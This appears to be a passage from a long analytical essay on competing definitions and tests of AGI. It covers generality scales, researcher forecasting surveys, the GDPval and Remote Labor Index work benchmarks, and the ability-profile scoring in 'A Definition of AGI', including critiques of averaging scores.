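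Others define the same label differently. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, published after Astra's launch, the consultancy Forrester says that "competent AGI" is now here, by which it means a system that works in a specific domain under close supervision. A system confined to one domain would be in the narrow column of the DeepMind grid, so Forrester's announcement does not show that any system has reached DeepMind's Level 2.

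"Levels of AGI" is hard to assign to one family of definitions, but it is mostly task-based. It uses "capabilities" to mean what a system can accomplish, which it measures by performance on tasks. It also requires the ability to learn new skills, as a capability-based definition would, and it grades autonomy on a separate scale, as a choice about how people use a system. For testing, it is best treated as a task-based definition with an added test of learning. Evidence of long unsupervised runs would not raise a system's rating unless the runs also showed better performance or greater breadth.

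### Generality as a matter of degree

The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. They propose five steps, plus a zero for a system that can do nothing in any domain:

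- **G.1:** The system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related ones.
- **G.2:** It masters a group of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3:** It works across several domains that call for different mental abilities.
- **G.4:** It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** It can do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

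They place AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, because driving combines many related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3. These placements are also dated, but they show that the scale separates AlphaGo from the car, which would be equally narrow on the DeepMind grid.

The objection is fair to the grid but less fair to the text around it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance, and a range can be wider or narrower. The five steps, however, don't specify how well a system must perform or compared with whom, so a system that "works" in most domains at well below a skilled adult's level might be at G.4. The scale is therefore best used to set the range of tasks, alongside a separate threshold for performance. It also doesn't specify where AGI begins, so anyone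 who wants a yes or no answer has to choose a step. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks the early language models were already AGI, in effect chooses G.3.

### One sentence, two tests

In December 2024, days after OpenAI released its o1 model in full, employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that the company had already achieved AGI. He conceded that o1 was not "better than any human at any task", but said it was "better than most humans at most tasks". In *OpenAI employee claims AGI*, Al-Sibai called this a convenient and unconventional definition. It also leaves some settings open. The table adds the word "cognitive" to Kazemi's phrase and fills in the settings in two ways, both defensible readings of "better than most humans at most cognitive tasks".

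| Setting | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | All adults | Adults who regularly use the skill in question |
| Range of tasks | Written tasks from public benchmarks | Unpublished tasks that outsiders choose from many fields, some of which require learning a new skill |
| Threshold | Beats more than half of the group once | Beats more than half of the group in at least nine attempts out of ten |
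| Aggregation rule | More than half of the tasks | At least 90% of the tasks |
| Tools and help | Any tools, and people may adjust the instructions between attempts | The same tools as the human participants, and no hints |
| Cost and time | No limit | No more than a skilled person would charge and take |
| Physical work | Excluded | Excluded |

Only the last row is the same in both columns, because "cognitive" settles it.

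The lenient version requires published scores and a baseline from ordinary adults on the same questions. That baseline makes specialised tasks easy to pass. Most adults know no Finnish, for instance, so a system that translates it clumsily will beat nearly all of them. A claimant could assemble the evidence from existing results if the human baselines exist.

The strict version needs a new study. Suppose the testers choose 200 tasks and recruit 30 skilled people for each, such as accountants for the accounting tasks and translators for the translations. They need 6,000 human results before they can score the system, and then 2,000 runs of the system, with a record of each run's cost and duration. They also have to keep the tasks secret until the test. A system that translates Finnish clumsily now fails that task. A system could easily pass the lenient version and fail the strict one.

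Even with every row of the table filled in, the definition's word order leaves open whether to count by task or by person. For example, suppose a system is compared with three people on an essay, a sum and a translation. It beats Ann at the essay and the sum, Ben only at the essay, and Carla only at the sum. Counted by task, it has beaten most of the people on most of the tasks, since it wins against two of the three at both the essay and the sum. Counted by person, it has beaten only Ann on most of the tasks, because Ben and Carla each beat it on two out of three. Both versions in the table count by task. An evaluator who wants to know whether the machine is more capable overall than a typical individual should count by person, which means giving every participant all the tasks instead of recruiting different people for each.

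## Testing whether a system can do the work people are paid for

Most task-based definitions of AGI measure systems against paid work, since a wage is good evidence that somebody wanted the result. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed one of the simplest in 2005, as a replacement for the Turing test. A program passes his "employment test" if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and he measured progress in AI by the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include financial examiner, computer programmer, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner.

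OpenAI's 2018 Charter requires AGI to be autonomous, which needs a separate test, and to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The work requirement is easier to meet than Nilsson's test because it covers only most work, but harder because systems have to outperform people, not just do an acceptable job. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that OpenAI published new principles that year that put less weight on AGI.

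Surveys of AI researchers need more exact wording because respondents must date the event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that set a lower and more precise bar, with tasks taken from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and what they involve.

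| Definition | What it counts | Required quality | Must it be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Jobs | Acceptable | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Charter | "Most economically valuable work" | Better than humans | Not stated |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Yes |
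| Human-level machine intelligence (2019 survey) | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid for the task in 2019 | Not stated |

The survey definitions all refer to "machines" in the plural, and the 2019 wording includes the word "collectively". Thousands of narrow programs, such as one for tax returns and another for X-rays, could therefore meet a definition together, even though none of them is general. A definition of AGI based on one of them would also need to require that a single system do all the work.

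### Physical work and the coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing a household robot by having it enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to find the machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. The Foresight Institute's essay *AI*, which discusses robots such as Willow Garage's PR2, uses the coffee test as shorthand for how adaptable a machine needs to be. The essay expresses doubt that any robot of the time could come close to passing, "much less the full Nilsson Test".

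Software without a body fails the coffee test and can't clean houses, which is on Nilsson's list, so skill at office work alone isn't enough to pass the employment test. The two main benchmarks of paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, leave out physical tasks. That makes them much easier to run, but a perfect score would support a claim only about work done at a computer.

### Ninety percent of the tasks and none of the jobs

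Whether a system qualifies as AGI can depend on whether the definition counts tasks or jobs. A hypothetical economy has ten jobs, each made up of ten tasks that take the same time and earn the same pay. A system that can do nine of the ten tasks in every job can do 90 of the economy's 100 tasks, which is clearly "most" of them, but it can't do any job from start to finish. It would also miss the 2019 survey's threshold by one task, because that definition requires *more* than 90%. If the 90 tasks instead made up nine complete jobs, the system could do nine jobs rather than none.

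A system can score zero jobs and still greatly reduce the need for workers. If it does nine of a job's ten tasks without taking up any human time, each worker has only the tenth task left and can serve ten times as many customers. A firm with ten bookkeepers and no extra customers could then manage with one, and nine people would lose their jobs although the system could not do any of those jobs alone. Counting whole jobs is therefore a good test of whether machines can replace people completely, but it doesn't reliably predict how many people employers will need.

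A third option is to count wages, which gives more weight to better-paid work. In the example, counting wages gives the same result as counting tasks because every task earns the same. But if the tenth task, such as signing off the accounts, earned half of the pay, the system would do 90% of the tasks but only 50% of the work by value, which is not "most".

### Quality, cost and adoption

The median worker is a sensible comparison for questions about employment, because an employer filling a vacancy will probably hire someone average. Grace and colleagues wrote only "human workers", so one respondent could picture a typical accountant and another the best accountant in the country.

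Cost can matter as much as quality. Read literally, "better and more cheaply" excludes a machine that does the work equally well for a tenth of the price, although most employers would buy it. The Charter doesn't mention cost, so a system that outperformed lawyers would count even if it cost ten times as much as they do.

What machines could do differs from what people use them for. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Adoption is easier to observe, since it leaves records of hiring and spending, but it can lag far behind feasibility. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, points out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Adoption data also reflect what clients want to buy, which doesn't show whether an AI system could do the work. For example, OpenAI's *Work at the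 Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

### One survey, two dates

Forecasts can depend heavily on how a milestone is worded. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

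The 69-year gap is strange, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The ten-job economy doesn't explain it. In that example, the gap between tasks and jobs comes from the one task in ten that the system can't do, but high-level machine intelligence can do every task.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they offer several possibilities:

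- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Respondents had to think about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before they gave a date for all occupations. Going through examples may have made automation seem harder.
- Some respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.
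- Some may have answered about adoption, despite the instruction.

Physical work looks like the weakest of these. The survey also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, while healthcare practitioners came third, with 56. If respondents had seen physical work as the main obstacle, they would probably have named more jobs like plumbing and fewer like mathematics.

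The gap appears in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported forecasts from 352 researchers, who predicted high-level machine intelligence in 2061 and put full automation of labor 122 years away. In 2022, the forecasts were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation of labor.

Even the format of the question affected the answers. Some respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and others gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. The first group put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. These forecasts are three years old, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. But anyone who reports that AI researchers expect human-level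 AI by a certain date should still say which milestone and which survey the date comes from.

### GDPval: blind comparison of single deliverables

Benchmarks of paid work use finished work that someone can inspect instead of forecasts. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, counting an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks don't need physical work. This gave 44 of the 831 occupations for which they calculated wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation from a price list.

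To score a system, an expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The experts can't always have been blind to the source, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

When GDPval came out, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win or tie 57% of their comparisons, so 74% is better than parity. The Charter's word "outperform" arguably excludes ties, but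 the 60% of wins would still be most of the tasks.

An average like this doesn't show how bad the failures are. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of cases the new reviewer preferred the model's work, and two experts picked the same winner only 71% of the time.

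GDPval also shows what happens to the cost advantage when somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the price of running the model, R the cost of the review, w the model's win rate and H the cost of the human doing the task. On average H was $361 and R was $86. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, which makes it look 474 times cheaper than a person. But its win rate was 39%, so the expected cost was about $1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307, a saving of only 15%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and using it cost more than doing everything by hand. With these figures, a model has to win about a quarter of the time before it is worth trying at all.

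At a 74% success rate, the same calculation gives about $180 plus the price of the model, which is half the human cost if the model is cheap. Review accounts for nearly half of that expense. The calculation leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which could easily exceed the savings. But it probably also understates the cost of human work, because it uses the median wage for each occupation and the experts were much more experienced than the median worker.

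### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects for a client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from work that freelancers had already done, most of it found through Upwork. Each of the 240 projects includes a written brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work. One requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. Another requires an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for particular instruments, which took a person 30 hours.

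Three human evaluators compare the system's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it passes. To pass, the work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and be work that "would be accepted by a reasonable client". The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The index also reports the dollar value of the projects a system completes. As a share of the total, this can differ greatly from the automation rate. The 240 projects cost $143,991 in total, but half of them cost $200 or less. A system that completed only the cheapest half would have an automation rate of 50% but would earn at most $24,000, or 17% of the total.

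At launch in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or 6 out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from one of the index's two developers, gives much higher rates for newer models, with GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, or 38 projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5, the figure from the July announcement.

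In one example the Center shows, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring around a different stone much better than earlier models did, but its rounded prongs still looked unprofessional. In another, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom renovation, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, which may be why an AI judge that the Center built passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators passed it on 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them, but its pass rate isn't a reliable measure of how much work a system can do.

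### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them for the benchmark | Freelancers had mostly done them for clients |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, graphics |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% (very high reasoning effort) | 2.5% (medium effort) |
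| Highest score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

Better models don't explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 is in both columns. The effort settings differ, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of almost 70 points.

The length of the projects may not explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Longer projects do leave more room for error, since a system that gets each part right 74% of the time would get all five parts of a five-part project right only 22% of the time, if the parts were independent. Brand and Burnham give the longer projects as one of two reasons for the low scores, and win rates within GDPval do fall as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall with the time a person needed, and may even rise slightly. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and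 finish some long ones in minutes. Scores are also low on APEX-Agents, whose tasks from banking, consulting and law take a person only two hours on average. The best score in February was 30%, far below the best score on GDPval.

The evidence better supports Brand and Burnham's other reason, the kind of output. Projects in the Remote Labor Index had to produce something evaluators could see or hear in a web viewer, so the benchmark is weighted towards visual and audio work, where models are weaker than with text. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, lists amateurish quality as the most common problem in failed projects, at 45.6%, followed by incomplete work at 35.7%. The early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are similar to GDPval's tasks, as well as logos and sound effects.

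The client standard probably isn't what makes the Remote Labor Index harder. GDPval's experts rank the work, so a usable deliverable that is slightly worse than the professional's counts as a loss. The index's evaluators fail work that doesn't meet the brief as well as the professional's or is of *significantly* lower quality, so they might forgive a small flaw. Some of GPT-5's "acceptable but subpar" work on GDPval might have satisfied a reasonable client.

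The harness also made a difference. Brand and Burnham suspected that the first results understated what models could do, because the agents had only one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The developers told Brand and Burnham that they had since added software and extended the time limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after these changes. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises the work before submission. The leaderboard doesn't include any older model rerun under these conditions, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4% to 15.8% came from better models and how much from better conditions. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, which the Center attributes to Fable 5's higher prices.

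Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval's results show that AI can help with writing, web search and administrative tasks that many professions share, but that GDPval can't measure whether AI can automate whole projects. Patwardhan and colleagues concede part of this, listing as a limitation that GDPval's tasks come with all the necessary context, while real workers often have to find out what the task is. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

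That criticism also applies to the Remote Labor Index, whose projects come with complete instructions and exclude anything that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham conclude that neither benchmark measures what it is named for, and that even very high scores would show that AI can take over isolated tasks, not entire jobs. They seem right, since freelancers usually have to ask their clients questions and answer theirs.

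Results for the newest models are also mixed. GPT-6 Astra, which prompted September's claims of AGI, was not clearly the best on either of two tests of office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, which ranks models against each other rather than against people. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so on the usual Elo scale it would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra also took fewer steps per task (24 against 45), which may partly explain its lower score. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, Astra completed 42.6%. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, completed 45.9%, or four more tasks.

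### From tasks to output

A system can greatly speed up a task without increasing a company's final output as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in coding, each release involved about twice as much coding as before.

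One explanation is that coding was never most of the work. Someone has to decide what to build, check it, fix it and agree to publish it. If coding takes up a share c of the time needed for a release, and AI makes only that part 2.8 times faster, the number of releases goes up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − c) + c / 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when c is about 36%, so the two results are consistent if coding made up that share of the job and nothing else got faster. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain.

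Some of the extra code may also have been poor, unnecessary, or written for projects that were later abandoned. The flat downloads give some support to this, since extra releases have little value if nobody wants them. But downloads also depend on how much software people have time to use, which AI coding tools don't change.

Either way, a high score on a list of tasks is weak evidence about output unless the list includes the tasks that limit the rest of the work. The same is true of the ten-job economy, where the tenth task limits output. Brand and Burnham expect other digital professions to change as programming has, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. If so, people will be left with the tasks that are measured worst by benchmarks that give complete instructions and allow no follow-up questions.

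### Who chooses the tasks

The main weakness of task-based definitions is that someone making a claim about AGI can choose the tasks to suit it, even without being dishonest. OpenAI restricted GDPval to mostly digital occupations and left out tasks that depend on proprietary software or on communication between people. The Remote Labor Index started with 64 categories of freelance work and ended with 23. Both selections had sensible practical reasons, but GDPval ended up with many documents and the Remote Labor Index with a lot of animation. People can now cite 74% on GDPval to claim that AGI has arrived, or 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index to deny it.

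Both benchmarks keep most of their tasks secret, which makes it harder to train systems for them. A better list of tasks would also come from outsiders and would weight each task by what employers pay for it. O\*NET and public wage statistics make this weighting possible in principle.

Which work is "economically valuable" changes over time, and this would be harder to deal with. Once a machine translates documents for almost nothing, translation earns much less and counts for less in any list weighted by current wages. A system could therefore improve every year and never reach "most" of the valuable work, because whatever it learns to do loses value. The 2019 survey avoided part of this problem by comparing machines with people paid to do the task in that year. A definition that counts wages should also fix a date.

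The best argument for these definitions is that they measure what employers and workers care about. An employer wants to know whether a system will get the accounts right, and a bookkeeper wants to know whether the firm will still need bookkeepers. Neither can learn this directly from a score for memory or reasoning. Clients also have a reason to judge paid work carefully, because they bear the consequences if they accept a bad floor plan. But a test built from existing jobs can't easily show whether a system could learn a job that doesn't exist yet, as people do whenever a new occupation appears.

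## Testing a system's profile of human mental abilities

Psychologists usually predict how people will do at unfamiliar work or study by measuring underlying abilities, such as memory and reasoning, with problems that don't come from any particular job. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, applies this method to machines. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence.

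### A map of human abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. For example, factor analysis would put number series and pattern puzzles under one ability and vocabulary under another if people who are good at number series are usually good at pattern puzzles too, but only slightly more likely than others to have a large vocabulary. The theory draws on more than a century of such test results and arranges abilities in three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as visual processing, are in the middle, and the g factor, which Goertzel had in mind when he chose the term "AGI", is at the top.

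Psychologists treat fluid and crystallized intelligence as separate broad abilities because they change differently with age, even though people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Fluid intelligence is reasoning in new situations, and crystallized intelligence is knowledge and skill that a person has learned. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, summarise studies in which fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallized knowledge lasts longer.

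Almost all major intelligence tests since the late 1990s have followed the theory, some without acknowledgment. Some psychologists still criticize it, and *A Definition of AGI* cites some of them.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* requires an AGI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten broad abilities worth 10% each, and counts a system as AGI if it scores 100%. The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, though the paper accepts that other weights could be reasonable.

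Each ability is divided into several parts, each worth a set number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), understanding what other people know or believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). The example planning task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights and a friend to meet on certain dates. The adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards without knowing the rule and must work it out from being told "right" or "wrong".

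The researchers describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. They sometimes name a dataset, but they usually treat a good score on it as necessary but not sufficient, and they expect testers to add the best tests available at the time. They also recommend rewording questions, in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This approach makes the definition harder to game than a fixed benchmark, but two careful testers can give the same system different scores, which the researchers accept.

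The definition leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch, because the researchers want to measure the mind rather than a robot's motors and sensors. It also leaves out specialised know-how that employers pay for. The researchers ignore economic value because, they argue, narrow technology can have plenty of it. The iPhone, for example, has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

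The "well-educated adult" standard is more demanding than it sounds. The researchers explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not someone with a college degree. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, so many graduates would probably lose points. Data on how many would help, but Burnell and colleagues count this definition among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

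### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

The researchers scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
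| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
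| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

*A Definition of AGI* also gives GPT-5's total as 58%. The totals differ by one point because working memory is 5% in the paper's summary table and 4% in its detailed one.

A third of the 30-point improvement came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Reasoning added another 7 points and mathematics 6. The score stayed at 0 out of 4 on the part of memory retrieval that tests for invented facts. One question in that part asks what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought there.

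GPT-5's profile is jagged. It has full marks in mathematics and none for remembering yesterday's conversation, which most people do without trying. Either score alone would misrepresent the system's overall ability, so the researchers recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

Results from other systems suggest that some of GPT-5's gaps were easier to close than others. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reviews the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points. Adam Khoja also co-authored the definition. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's Claude models invented answers far less often. A Claude model might therefore have earned points for accuracy in 2025 that GPT-5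 missed. Progress was slower in judging whether a video was physically plausible, and the best models did only slightly better than chance.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close nearly all of the gaps. The exception was long-term memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on their essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Full marks on the other nine abilities add up to only 90%, so such a model would need at least half of the points for memory storage.

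The published scores are old by the standards of the field. In August 2026, the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Jolakoski and colleagues used the GPT-5 figures as "frontier-model scores" in a paper dated September 20, more than two weeks after Astra's release. These scores don't show whether Astra is AGI. Astra's results in mathematics don't help determine this either, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics.

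### Whether notes count as memory

A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed after its release. Khoja and Hiscott compare this to amnesia, because the model starts each session afresh. Developers mainly get round the problem by putting a long history into the context window, the text that a model can take in at once, or by storing documents outside the model and having it look up the relevant ones.

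*A Definition of AGI* calls these methods "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one. The researchers object to long contexts because rereading a whole history takes a lot of computation, too much text can overload the model's attention, and the method fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. They think looking things up hides two problems: models can't reliably recall what they learned in training, and they have no lasting record of their own experience. The blog post *Continual Learning* adds that information disappears once the context is full, and gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

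Another blog post, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, calls the lack of memory debatable because ChatGPT has a form of it. The approach of Burnell and colleagues also favours counting notes as memory, because they test what the whole product can accomplish, not how it does so. By that standard, a robot that checks a watering log and waters the right plants has remembered which ones to water.

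The sample questions in *A Definition of AGI* make it hard to tell whether a system has learned something or saved a note about it. One asks for the user's shopping list, and another asks the system to name a person it met the day before. A product could answer both from saved notes, and its answers would not show that it had. If testers allow built-in tools, GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage applies only to one product at one time, and better note-taking could raise it. If they want to know whether the model itself learns, they have to turn note-taking off and report that they did.

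Notes can't replace everything that memory does. A person with amnesia who keeps a diary can look up an appointment, but can't learn the piano by reading about last week's practice. Most of the memory tasks in the definition involve remembering names, stories, lists or rules, which are easy to write down. A system could pass all of these by saving notes and looking them up, yet still make the same bookkeeping mistakes in its hundredth week as in its first. A better test of learning from practice would be a month of work with corrections, followed by new cases that no saved note covers.

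Recent evidence supports both sides. GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that saved text can do much of what people use memory for within one task. But the model's weights didn't change, and results from a short game are weak evidence of how a system would perform over months of office work. When Khoja and Hiscott wrote, changing the weights of a model in use was mostly a proposal. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in August 2025 that a model could perhaps update its weights while it works through a long context.

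### Averaging a profile that contains a zero

The total score is an ordinary average, so points for one ability make up for missing points in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a severe weakness in one ability should limit the others, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on storing what one has learned. *A Definition of AGI* makes much the same point, comparing the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, but its total score doesn't reflect this.

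Fourati replaces the average with a family of power means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the power mean is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where p controls how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. With p = 1, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For two abilities with scores of 100% and 25%, the three means are 62.5%, 50% and 40%. At the extreme, as p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score counts.

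Fourati applied the generalized mean to the GPT-5 profile that adds up to 58%. The geometric mean was 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. Averaging the results over every p from −1 to 1 gave 24%. He recommended this average as a single summary because he considered the arithmetic mean too generous and the harmonic mean too harsh.

GPT-5 has a score of zero, which would normally make its geometric mean zero rather than 16%. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with 0.000001, which he describes as a minimum detectable level of competence. The 16% result requires this number to mean one millionth of full marks. But Fourati defines the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0.000001 would be a hundred times smaller relative to full marks, and the geometric mean would be about 10%.

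The table shows how each measure changes when the score for long-term memory storage varies and the other nine scores stay the same.

| Value used for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| One millionth of full marks | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |
| 1% of full marks | 58% | 39% | 9% | 36% |
| 10% of full marks | 59% | 50% | 38% | 49% |

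The nine nonzero scores, written as fractions, multiply to about 0.0091. Multiplying that by 0.000001 and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16%. Using 0.01 instead of 0.000001 gives 0.394, or 39%.

No test of GPT-5 could distinguish between these rows, except perhaps the last. The definition awards whole points, so the lowest possible score above zero on an ability is one point out of ten. A model that remembered one shopping list in a hundred would probably score zero, the same as one that remembered none. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on a number that Fourati chose to keep the formula working, and the combined measure depends on it to a lesser extent.

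This also weakens one of his conclusions. He simulated a future model, labelled "GPT-6?", that differed from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage, and found that a modest gain in the weakest ability greatly improved the overall result. The ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, and the geometric mean from 16% to 55%. But most of the rise in the geometric mean comes from moving the memory score above the floor. A memory score of 10% would bring the geometric mean to 50%, and raising that score to 30% would add only about five points.

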